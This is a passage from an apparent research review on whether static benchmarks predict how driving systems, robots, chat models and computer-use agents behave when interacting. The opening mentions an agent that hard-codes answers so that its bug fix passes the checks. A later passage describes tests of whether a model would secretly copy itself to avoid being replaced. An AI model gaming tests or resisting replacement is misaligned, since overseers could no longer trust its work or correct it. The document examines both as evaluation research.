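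An interactive test can also mislead. In the position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two agents that each submit a bug fix that passes all the automatic checks. Both get the same score, even though one found the underlying fault and the other hard-coded answers for the cases the checks cover.

Cherep and colleagues state the problem in general terms. Let *M* be the score, and let φ be the property we care about, such as whether an agent's repairs are robust. If there are two agents, π₁ and π₂, for which

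M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂),

then the score does not identify the property. This can happen whether or not the inputs are fixed, and their main complaint is about tests that score only the outcome.

A result from robotics suggests that interactive tests do not automatically measure mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. Raffin and colleagues controlled walking robots with simple oscillators, which moved the joints in a rhythm and ignored the sensors. On the usual benchmarks, the oscillators were competitive with controllers that had learned to use their sensors. These benchmarks are interactive, because each movement changes what the robot senses next. Yet a controller could do well on them without using its sensors, so it is hard to see how it could have mastered any sensorimotor contingencies. Adding noise to the sensors unexpectedly favored the oscillators, which kept working while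 the learned controllers became much worse.

### Could enough fixed histories do the same job?

The idea that interaction reveals something no fixed test could faces a powerful objection. If the model and the harness stay the same, they determine how likely the agent is to take each possible next action, given any history of what it has seen and done. A table of all these probabilities would contain everything the agent is disposed to do, at every turn and in every environment.

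The table and the environment's responses would be enough to calculate the probability of any run, so interaction would add only what the environment contributes. The table would be finite for most models, since they accept a limited number of tokens.

The table gets longer if the harness keeps notes from earlier sessions, because the histories have to include them, and a new table is needed if the developer continues to train the model. In either case, the table would include every disposition. Defenders of the sensorimotor theory would also find it hard to reject the objection, because they explain mastery in terms of potential action, and the table lists potential actions.

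The objection therefore succeeds as a claim about what is possible in principle. If the environment's contribution counts as part of the agent's competence, as it might on McKitrick's view, the tester also needs to know about the environment but can study it separately.

In practice, nobody could write the table. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and an agent may read far more than 1,000 tokens during a job. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The tester has to choose which histories to include, and choosing well requires knowing which ones the agent is likely to bring about.

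Suppose an agent would delete an important file in one out of every 10,000 histories that a tester might write. A benchmark with 1,000 of these histories has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. But the agent may have a habit of tidying up before it finishes, which leads it to such a case in one run out of 20. A tester who watches 100 runs then has only about a 0.6% chance of never seeing the deletion.

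Fixed inputs are also often better for testing rare events that the tester can foresee. If the power fails halfway through a payment once in every 10,000 runs, 100 runs will probably not include a failure. A tester who thinks of this case can write a history in which the power fails and test the agent on it immediately. Interaction is good for finding situations that the agent creates for itself.

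Perhaps a tester doesn't need anything like the whole table. O'Regan and Degenaar say the brain doesn't need a list of every possible movement, and a tester could similarly look for laws instead. If an agent reads the error message in fifty varied contexts, it will probably read it in the next one.

How well we can generalise from one history of an agent to another depends on how regular the agent's behaviour is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite many studies in which language models gave very different answers after small changes of wording that didn't affect the meaning. This makes generalising riskier with language models than with a person, though the risk may well differ between models.

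Realistic histories are also hard to make up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare two ways of finding out whether a model would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. With a questionnaire, researchers can tell the model that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it can copy itself, then ask whether it would. An agent working at that company would instead receive messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think it would be extremely hard to reproduce all this in a written description.

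A tester could get around the difficulty by recording what an agent reads as it works and using the recordings as fixed questions. The result would be a static benchmark, possibly a very good one, but the tester would have to run the agent to make it. A new agent with different habits would get into different situations, so the tester would need new recordings.

### What does the theory add?

Researchers who evaluate AI agents already argue for interactive tests without relying on O'Regan and Noë's theory. Cherep and colleagues draw on psychology, economics and the study of animal behaviour. They cite nothing on sensorimotor contingencies, but they also conclude that researchers should study the "agent-in-environment".

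Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young start from the fact that, in practice, a model answering a questionnaire and an agent built on the same model receive different inputs, can do different things, get different amounts of feedback and process information differently. They draw a conclusion about propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, and set capabilities aside. They also leave open the empirical question of whether questionnaire answers predict an agent's behaviour. This position is safer than the four-step argument, which is an attempt to derive the answer from a definition of competence.

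The theory is more useful for suggesting experiments. O'Regan and Noë distinguished contingencies that depend on the sense organ from those that depend on the object. For an AI agent, this suggests changing the harness while keeping the task the same, as Liu and Han did, and then changing the environment while keeping the harness the same.

Cherep and colleagues have done something like the second experiment. In earlier work, they built software that sits between an agent and a shopping website and alters details such as prices and ratings. The agents were far more sensitive to these details than human shoppers. But changing a price alters what the agent sees without altering how its actions affect what it sees.

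A tester could change that dependence by making the "back" button empty the shopping basket, much as the sea monster rearranged the engineers' controls. With a fixed question, the tester could show the agent an empty basket and ask what it would do next. But the tester would have to let the agent use the site to learn how many baskets it would empty before it stopped pressing the button.

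## Do scores on recorded data predict how driving systems and robots behave?

Suppose a company trains a driving system to copy human drivers and then tests it on recordings of other drivers. At each moment the system sees what the driver saw, and the testers compare its steering with the driver's. If it steers a little too far left, the next frame still shows the road from the middle of the lane, whereas on a real road the next view would be from slightly further left. Careful drivers rarely get into that position, so the system has had little chance to learn how to get out of it, and its next mistake may be bigger.

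Imitation learning trains a system to act by copying recorded behaviour. Researchers who use it for cars and robots have for years compared systems' scores on recordings with their actual behaviour, and they find a gap that is sometimes enormous. But much of the gap comes from poorly chosen recordings and crude scoring, and testers can narrow it without letting the system act.

### How mistakes add up

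Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Let *T* be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for being off the road and 0 for being on it. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

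J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square appears because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to go wrong and also more time to suffer for it.

This is an upper limit that some tasks come close to, but many don't, because a mistake often does little lasting harm. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a better limit for such tasks. If a wrong action would add at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the imitator's extra cost is at most *uTε*, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But *ε* here is the error rate in the situations the imitator gets into, which recordings of the expert don't provide. The paper's training method, DAgger, gets this information by letting the imitator act and asking the expert what the imitator should have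 done.

Two hypothetical delivery robots each have to follow a path for 100 steps. At each step on the path, both have a 1% chance of leaving it. Once off the path, one robot never returns, while the other has a 50% chance of returning at each step.

The robot that never recovers is off the path at step *t* with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 steps off the path. For the robot that recovers, the probability *p* of being off the path follows

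pₜ = 0.5 pₜ₋₁ + 0.01 (1 − pₜ₋₁),

starting from zero. It soon settles at about 2%, so this robot spends only about 2 steps off the path. If the path is 200 steps long, the totals are about 114 and 4.

The formula with the square is useless here, since it only guarantees that a robot will spend at most 100 of its 100 steps off the path. It is more informative when mistakes are rare. With an error rate of 0.1%, the robot that never recovers spends about 4.9 steps off a 100-step path and 18.8 off a 200-step path, nearly four times as many.

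Both robots score 99% on a test that samples only steps on the path. A tester could easily tell them apart with a fixed test by showing each robot the view from a metre off the path and checking which way it turns. A complete table of the robots' responses would include this view, but a tester choosing a short list of views has to think of including it.

### When the square applies

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no learning method can prevent the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert from growing with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can act during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under fairly ordinary assumptions the shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length, for a given number of demonstrations. The expert must always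 do the same thing in the same situation, and the learner must be capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly. The learner must also use the same learned rules at every step and train with log loss, a standard measure of error. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks once the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

The assumption that the learner can represent the expert may matter a lot. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors did build up strongly with task length in its experiments, and suggests that this happens more because the learner can't represent the expert than because data is short.

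Foster and colleagues' result is about how many demonstrations a learner needs, so it is more useful for training a robot than for testing one. The two delivery robots still have the same score on ordinary steps, however they learned.

Imitation can fail more badly when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, because an imitator can't match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a small push die away, if the imitator responds smoothly and predictably to its current situation. Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. An imitator that copies the expert well enough to score highly on the demonstrations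 makes at least one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers.

More varied demonstrations can prevent an imitator's errors from growing. So can action chunking, in which the imitator chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before responding to anything new. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that basing each action on an older observation gives the same protection. So responding less promptly to its surroundings can sometimes make an agent better at dealing with them, which counts a little against equating skill with responsiveness.

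### What happened when researchers let the cars drive

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a simulated car. They measured each model's steering error on recordings, then had it attempt 25 trips. Among the half with the lowest error, the correlation between steering error and success in an unfamiliar town had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Of two models with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

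Codevilla and colleagues then improved the recordings, though the models still weren't driving during this test. The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings in which the expert had to correct for random disturbances, and to 0.77 when they added views from cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. These cameras show roughly what a car would see if it were pointing the wrong way, so they serve the same purpose as a view from a metre off the path.

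Recordings can also be too easy a test. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a planner that received no data about the car's surroundings. Its only input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent motion and whether it should turn left, turn right or go straight. On nuScenes, a popular set of driving recordings, its planned positions were on average 0.29 metres from where the human driver went, against 0.37 metres for the best camera-based planner in their comparison. The planner without cameras had slightly more collisions, and Zhai and colleagues call it an "impractical toy". It scored well because most of the driving in nuScenes is nearly straight, so a car's current motion is a good guide to where it will be in three seconds.

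*DriveE2E* (2025) later tested this planner in a simulator, where it completed 1% of its routes. But the planner also had the largest error of any on DriveE2E's own recordings, which contain more varied driving, so a harder test on recorded data was enough to show that it drove poorly.

The scoring method also matters. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 traffic scenarios. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds in a simulator and loses points for things like collisions and lack of progress.

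| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small network that ignores other cars | 86 | 54 |
| IDM, a simple rule for following a lane and keeping a distance | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 variations on that rule and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which is PDM-Closed with learned changes to the later part of each plan | 84 | 92 |

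Some of this disagreement comes from errors that accumulate. In one scenario, PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it had to drive, its errors compounded and it left the road. In the same scenario, IDM drove without trouble but got a poor open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human. That lane was a reasonable choice, so the poor score has little to do with interaction.

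An open-loop score can be a poor measure of how a planner drives, as PDM-Hybrid shows. Dauner and colleagues changed only the part of each plan after the first two seconds, which the simulated car never uses because the planner has made a new plan by then. This doubled the open-loop score and left the closed-loop score unchanged.

*NAVSIM* (2024) kept the recordings but changed the scoring. Its benchmark simulates a plan for a few seconds and checks whether the car would hit something, leave the road or fail to make progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from this benchmark with results from Bench2Drive, where systems drive 220 short routes in a simulator. For eight systems, the two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Distance from the human's path was a poor guide to driving quality.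 For seven systems, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, although the scores they list give about −0.14. The system that stayed closest to the human's path drove second worst.

The sample was only eight systems, and the two rankings still differed in places. SafeDrive, a very cautious system, came third on the recordings but fifth at driving, where it lost points for being slow. Wang and colleagues describe how a car that drives slightly too slowly may miss a green light, wait for the next one, fall behind and run out of time. In a four-second test, the same slowness barely lowers its score.

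Scores on recordings may be more reliable for comparing similar systems. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which prediction error and driving failures fell together in a regular way as researchers gave one type of model more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different types of model.

Closed-loop scores also have problems. On Bench2Drive, the same system's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. One system scored 65.89 or 73.86 depending on how the benchmark treated slow driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) argues that researchers have moved ride-comfort checks into closed-loop tests without asking whether the checks still measure what they were designed to measure.

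### Preparing the off-course views in advance

If recordings fall short because they lack off-course situations, a tester could try to supply them. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, did this in two stages. First, a planner receives a recorded scene and produces a four-second plan, and a simple simulation calculates where the car would end up. The planner then receives artificial views from positions the car could plausibly have reached by then. These positions extend up to two metres to either side of the human driver's position, as well as ahead of and behind it. Cao and colleagues generated all the views before they tested any planner.

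The planner gets a score for each view, and views near the place where its own plan would have taken it count for more. If *d* is the distance from that place, the weight is

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ² is 0.1. With distances in metres, a view half a metre away counts about 40 times as much as one a metre away. The final score is the score on the real scene multiplied by the weighted average for the artificial ones.

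This is still a static benchmark, since nothing the planner does changes what it sees. Its plan only affects how much each answer counts.

Cao and colleagues compared the results with eight seconds of closed-loop driving for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for the best test that used only the real scenes. Distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with driving quality. Most of the improvement over that distance measure therefore came from scoring plans sensibly, and the off-course views added a smaller amount. The method needed 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulation needed 80.

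To check whether the artificial views confused planners just by looking odd, Cao and colleagues tested a camera-based planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on real views, 61.0 on artificial copies of the same views, and 44.2 on the off-course views, so the drop came mainly from being off course.

Pseudo-simulation works partly because a car can't get far from its expected position in four seconds, so a dozen views cover most of the possibilities. One wrong command in a software project could lead to a much wider range of situations. Eight seconds is also too short for a slow car to miss a light and run out of time. Cao and colleagues compared their scores with results from a simulator, not with results from cars on real roads.

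### The robot arm that never moved

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four types of model to make a cheap robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling used between 12 and 200 human demonstrations for training, measured the models' errors on 25 others, and ran 930 trials on the real arm. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of its 110 trials.

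In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its resting position, so the failure wasn't a case of small errors adding up. Staying still kept the arm's view the same, and the same view led it to stay still again. No recording contained this failure, because the human demonstrators always moved eventually. Staying still was even correct during the short pause at the start of the recordings. When Cowling cut these pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 trials in 40 to 34 in 70. The error on recordings got slightly worse, though the two sets of recordings weren't quite comparable.

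The recordings were much more informative about what happened once the arm was moving. With 200 demonstrations, two of the models, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11). SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%, but among trials in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%.

Some of the failures were due to the lighting, which was dimmer in the trials than in the demonstrations. In brighter light, the model that hardly ever moved started moving in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Recordings made in dim light might have revealed some of that problem. Cowling's results also come from one task in one laboratory, so the exact numbers may not apply to other robots.

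Other researchers have found that scores on recorded data predict performance just as poorly. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.08 between a model's lowest error on recordings and how often a robot inserted an object after picking it up.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, predicted success better by counting only errors at moments when a robot has to be precise, which meant ignoring most of each recording. For example, a robot that carries a bottle across a table can lift it high or keep it low, but it has to put its gripper in the right place to grasp it. They also allowed for small differences in timing. Across 27 versions of their models in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success went from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be ideal. When they varied only the amount of training data, the ordinary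 error ranked the models in almost the reverse of the correct order, and the new measure largely corrected this. It was less reliable on tasks that the models hadn't trained on, and Huang and colleagues don't suggest that it can replace trials on a robot.

Their measure would probably have missed Cowling's main problem, because it leaves out periods when the robot is idle. To detect that problem, Cowling suggests a different fixed test, which shows a model the opening frames of a demonstration and checks whether its planned actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this test predicts which arms will start moving. It is sensible and easy to run, but Cowling suggested it only after the arm had stayed still in more than a hundred trials.

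## What do language models do in conversation that single questions do not show?

A chatbot's replies become part of what it reads next, so it can put itself in an awkward position, much as a robot can by getting its arm stuck. Suppose someone asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A chatbot might reasonably answer three hours. If the person then says that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The chatbot now has to abandon an answer it has given and perhaps explained at length.

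Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. The first piece gives the user's overall aim, and each later piece adds a detail. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that fitted best and rewording it. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or no pieces were left, so a model could make several attempts.

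The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving school maths problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising about twenty documents. All 15 models did worse overall when the instruction came in pieces, losing an average of 39% of their original scores. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for Python functions fell from 97.4 to 68.1. A summary figure in the same paper gives an average fall of 35%, but the detailed scores support 39%, since the models kept 61% of their original scores on average.

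When Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces of an instruction into a single message as a list, models scored 95.1% as well as on the original instruction, so rewording wasn't the main problem. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even when an instruction was sent in just two separate pieces.

The same two models translated a German document about as well two sentences at a time as they did all at once. A new sentence rarely changes how the earlier ones should be translated, whereas the detail about the melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

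### Less able or less reliable?

Laban and Hayashi ran each test ten times and measured each model's aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, which is roughly its score when things go well. Unreliability is the gap between its 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores. In conversation, aptitude was 16% lower on average than with a single message, and unreliability was 112% higher.

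This measure of aptitude is generous, so a high score is weak evidence that models keep most of their ability in conversation and just use it erratically. If a model solves a maths problem in two conversations out of ten, its 90th-percentile score is 100 and its 10th-percentile score is 0. It therefore has perfect aptitude and the greatest possible unreliability, although we wouldn't normally call someone good at a task she fails four times out of five.

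Some of the unreliability comes from randomness in how models choose words, which developers can almost eliminate by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. This reduced GPT-4o's unreliability on single messages from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models' outputs can still vary at that setting, and Laban and Hayashi suggest that a one-token difference early in a conversation can lead to larger differences later.

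### Did the models misunderstand the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models still have the ability to do these tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. In their view, answering early is a sensible strategy for a model trained to be helpful. Problems arise when the user adds a detail without objecting to the model's guess, and the model takes this as approval.

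They separate working out what the user wants from doing it. Let *C* be the conversation so far, *R* a reply, and *I* something the user might want. Then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C),

where the sum covers everything the user might want. The first factor is how likely the model is to give this reply if it knows what the user wants. The second is how likely it is to interpret the conversation in this way. Liu and colleagues think that the first factor stays about the same in conversation and the second gets worse.

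To test this, they added a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The model being tested then answers that request. The mediator follows guidelines that another language model wrote after comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. These are the average scores on four of the original six tasks:

| Model | All at once | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
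|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2's four scores for complete instructions average 91.1. If misunderstanding were the only problem, the model would have to misunderstand the user in nearly half of the conversations.

The mediator clearly helps, but the explanation is flawed. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the user has left out information the model needs. This is true halfway through a conversation, but by the end the user has revealed all of it, and a model given the same information in a list usually interprets it correctly.

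The formula also assumes that the rest of the conversation makes no difference once a model has identified what the user wants. If earlier mistakes make the model worse at a task it has correctly identified, the formula leaves out one cause of the drop in performance.

One of the mediator's guidelines is to collect facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. The mediator therefore both clarifies the request and removes everything the model has said, and either change could explain the improvement.

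### The effect of a model's own replies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that leaves almost nothing to misunderstand. The model receives a dictionary of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, so its accuracy must have dropped during the conversation.

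This might happen only because the conversation gets longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues wrote false histories in which the model appeared to have made a chosen proportion of mistakes, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They marked each turn relative to the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. If the last total was wrongly 45 and the next word was worth 7, the right answer was 52.

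The models made more new mistakes when the history contained more mistakes. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, and a text full of wrong sums tends to continue with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers when working on a new one.

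In one version of Laban and Hayashi's test, the user restated all the pieces in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received only a list of the pieces. The two final requests contained the same information in almost the same words, so the difference must come from the earlier conversation.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed the model's earlier replies from conversations and kept the user's messages. This recovered some of the accuracy lost when maths problems arrived in pieces. In some of the original failures, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it, or had wrongly decided the problem was impossible and stuck to that.

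They also found that, in real conversations between people and chatbots, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave answers as good as those based on the full text, or better. It helps explain this that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any of the earlier conversation.

Huang and colleagues used another model as a judge and found that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies wrongly carried something over from its earlier replies. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of analysing data and then asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug.

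When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, none of the mistakes they retested from the three most common categories recurred. They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than their length. That is probably right, but this test was very unlikely to show anything else. A model can't carry over a bug from code that is no longer in the conversation, and some of the mistakes would probably have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original replies in place.

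In one comparison, *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models the same written commentary on basketball and ice hockey games, both as one long text and as a 20-turn conversation. Thirteen models scored lower in the conversation, eight of them by less than 5 points. OpenAI's o1 fell from 81.4 to 63.3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed.

In another comparison, Yang and colleagues asked for the current score after each instalment of the commentary. Of the 19 models, 17 did better with 20 short instalments than with a single long one. GPT-4o went from 5% to 77%. A model that has already written down the score only needs to add the latest points. Short instalments are also easier to read correctly, so the written scores may not explain all of the improvement. The two exceptions were versions of o3-mini, whose early errors built up over the later turns.

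So relying on earlier replies seems to help when they are right and hurt when they are wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, found little sign that the small models they studied relied on earlier replies only when those replies were right. A model's last reply usually closely resembled the one before it, and this was about equally true whether the conversation ended with a right or a wrong answer. When they had GPT-4o identify the causes of the wrong answers, it attributed between 70% and 90% of the errors to earlier replies.

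These experiments don't rule out Liu and colleagues' explanation. Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from their own wrong sums, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking still lost about a third of its score when instructions came in pieces. The next step in the adding task is always clear, whereas in the other conversations the model also has to work out which of its earlier assumptions the user accepts. Misunderstanding and repeated mistakes may well both contribute to the lower scores.

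### Can training remove the fall?

Chen and colleagues trained small models to handle information that arrives in pieces. They chose problems that a model solved more often from a complete message than in conversation, and used reinforcement learning to improve its final reply. The model earned a reward for a correct answer, and a smaller one if its reply was also the kind that the untrained model would have given to the complete message.

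The training used only maths problems. Before it, Qwen2.5-7B's score on these problems in conversation was 73% of its score with a single message, and afterwards the gap disappeared. The same ratio rose from 37% to 69% for issuing commands, from 56% to 69% for database queries, and from 53% to 60% for code. Training on one kind of task can therefore remove the drop in conversation for that task and reduce it for others.

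A rival method rewards models for waiting to answer when the user hasn't yet given enough information. It did better than Chen and colleagues' method on database queries and code, partly because its training included code. But waiting doesn't help if the user gives complete but wrong information and corrects it later, since nothing appears to be missing. Chen and colleagues' method improved the models' scores in such conversations too.

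It is unclear how much of this applies to the leading models of late 2026, which none of these researchers tested. GPT-5.2, from 2025, lost a larger share of its score than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so general progress hadn't solved the problem by then. The newer models could do much better, especially if their developers have trained them on long conversations.

### Whose failure is it?

A defender of the sensorimotor view could say that we should expect these results. On this view, answering a complete question and dealing with information as it arrives are different skills, so a test of the first doesn't necessarily measure the second. Whether a model gets lost also depends on the user, because someone who puts everything in one message may never see it happen. The failure therefore seems to be a property of the model and user together rather than of the model alone.

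However, the model clearly remains competent with single messages. Laban and Hayashi advise a user whose chatbot has got lost to ask it for a summary of everything she has told it and paste that into a new conversation. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model had the ability all along, since it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. But it lacks the ability to do the task under the conditions of that conversation.

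The failure also doesn't require a user who responds to the model. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, the user's messages arrived in a fixed order whatever the model said, and the models still did much worse. Xuan and colleagues wouldn't count this as interaction, because the tester scripted every user message. Sinha and colleagues scripted the model's side of the conversation as well, and their test still reveals a weakness that single questions don't. Their method resembles the earlier suggestion of writing a context that already contains ten mistakes.

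This counts against the idea that only interaction can reveal such failures. But a list of single questions is still a poor way to find out how much a model's scores will drop in conversation. On issuing commands, Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0 with single messages and 71.0 in conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3.

Single-message scores still ranked the models in nearly the same order as conversation scores did. If we average Laban and Hayashi's scores for each of the 13 models that attempted all six tasks, the rank correlation between single messages and conversations is about 0.95. Someone who chose a model from its single-message scores would usually have chosen well, but would have greatly overestimated how well it performed in conversation.

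### Real users and simulated ones

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides a better example of a failure that belongs to a pair. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK received descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

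When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose actions about as well as these users did, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

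Bean and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%. So some of the loss happened before the model gave its advice, and more happened when people left the right suggestion out of their answers.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and only 7 of these 16 people added more later. The models' advice was also hard to use. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

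Nobody could discover all this by studying the model alone, because the failure was partly due to what people chose to mention and which advice they followed. This shows that medical knowledge isn't enough to make a model useful to a worried person who doesn't know which symptoms matter, not that the models lacked that knowledge.

Bean and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics and found the two largely uncorrelated. They then repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with the real ones'.

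A test with simulated users is interactive, but the simulated user is the model's environment, so if it behaves differently from a person, the model faces different situations than it would with real people. For example, a language model playing a patient has the whole case description in front of it and may mention a stiff neck that a real patient would forget.

Laban and Hayashi's simulated user was cooperative too. It always supplied enough information by the end, and it never misunderstood the model or gave up in frustration, so they think models would do even worse with real people. This may be true, but the simulation was harder on models in other ways. Liu and colleagues point out that it didn't correct the model's wrong assumptions, whereas a real person might write "no, that's not what I meant". Bean and colleagues saw some participants steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes.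 Real conversations also contain many messages that stand on their own, which gives the model fewer chances to get lost.

Testers who can't afford to recruit over a thousand people could use records of real conversations, as Huang and colleagues did. They would keep the user's messages and ask a new model for the next reply. The recorded user doesn't react to the new model, and her later messages may answer something that only the old model said. But she forgets things, changes the subject and complains as people do, so for some purposes this fixed test may be more realistic than an interactive one with a simulated user.

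## What do tool-using agents do that fixed tests do not show?

A test can let an agent act without requiring it to use anything it observes. Some benchmarks respond to every click but still give high scores to a program that never processes what is on the screen.

### The script that never looked

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied agents that operate computers and phones by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They ran a leading model on a benchmark and kept its actions from one successful attempt at each task. They then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeated those actions, clicking the same spots and typing the same text regardless of what the screen showed.

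| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Script copying the model | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The model was Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld and Claude Opus 4.6 on the other two. The MobileWorld results cover only 96 of the 201 tasks, because the rest were faulty or needed services that could not be run reliably.

OSWorld and MobileWorld are interactive evaluations in fixed environments. Each task always starts from the same saved state, but each click changes the screen. D'Oro and colleagues call them static benchmarks, which is a bit confusing given that interaction.

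The script can beat the model it copies because it repeats only successes. Suppose the model succeeds at task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the researchers record *k* attempts. The script has something to copy unless all *k* attempts fail, so its chance of success is

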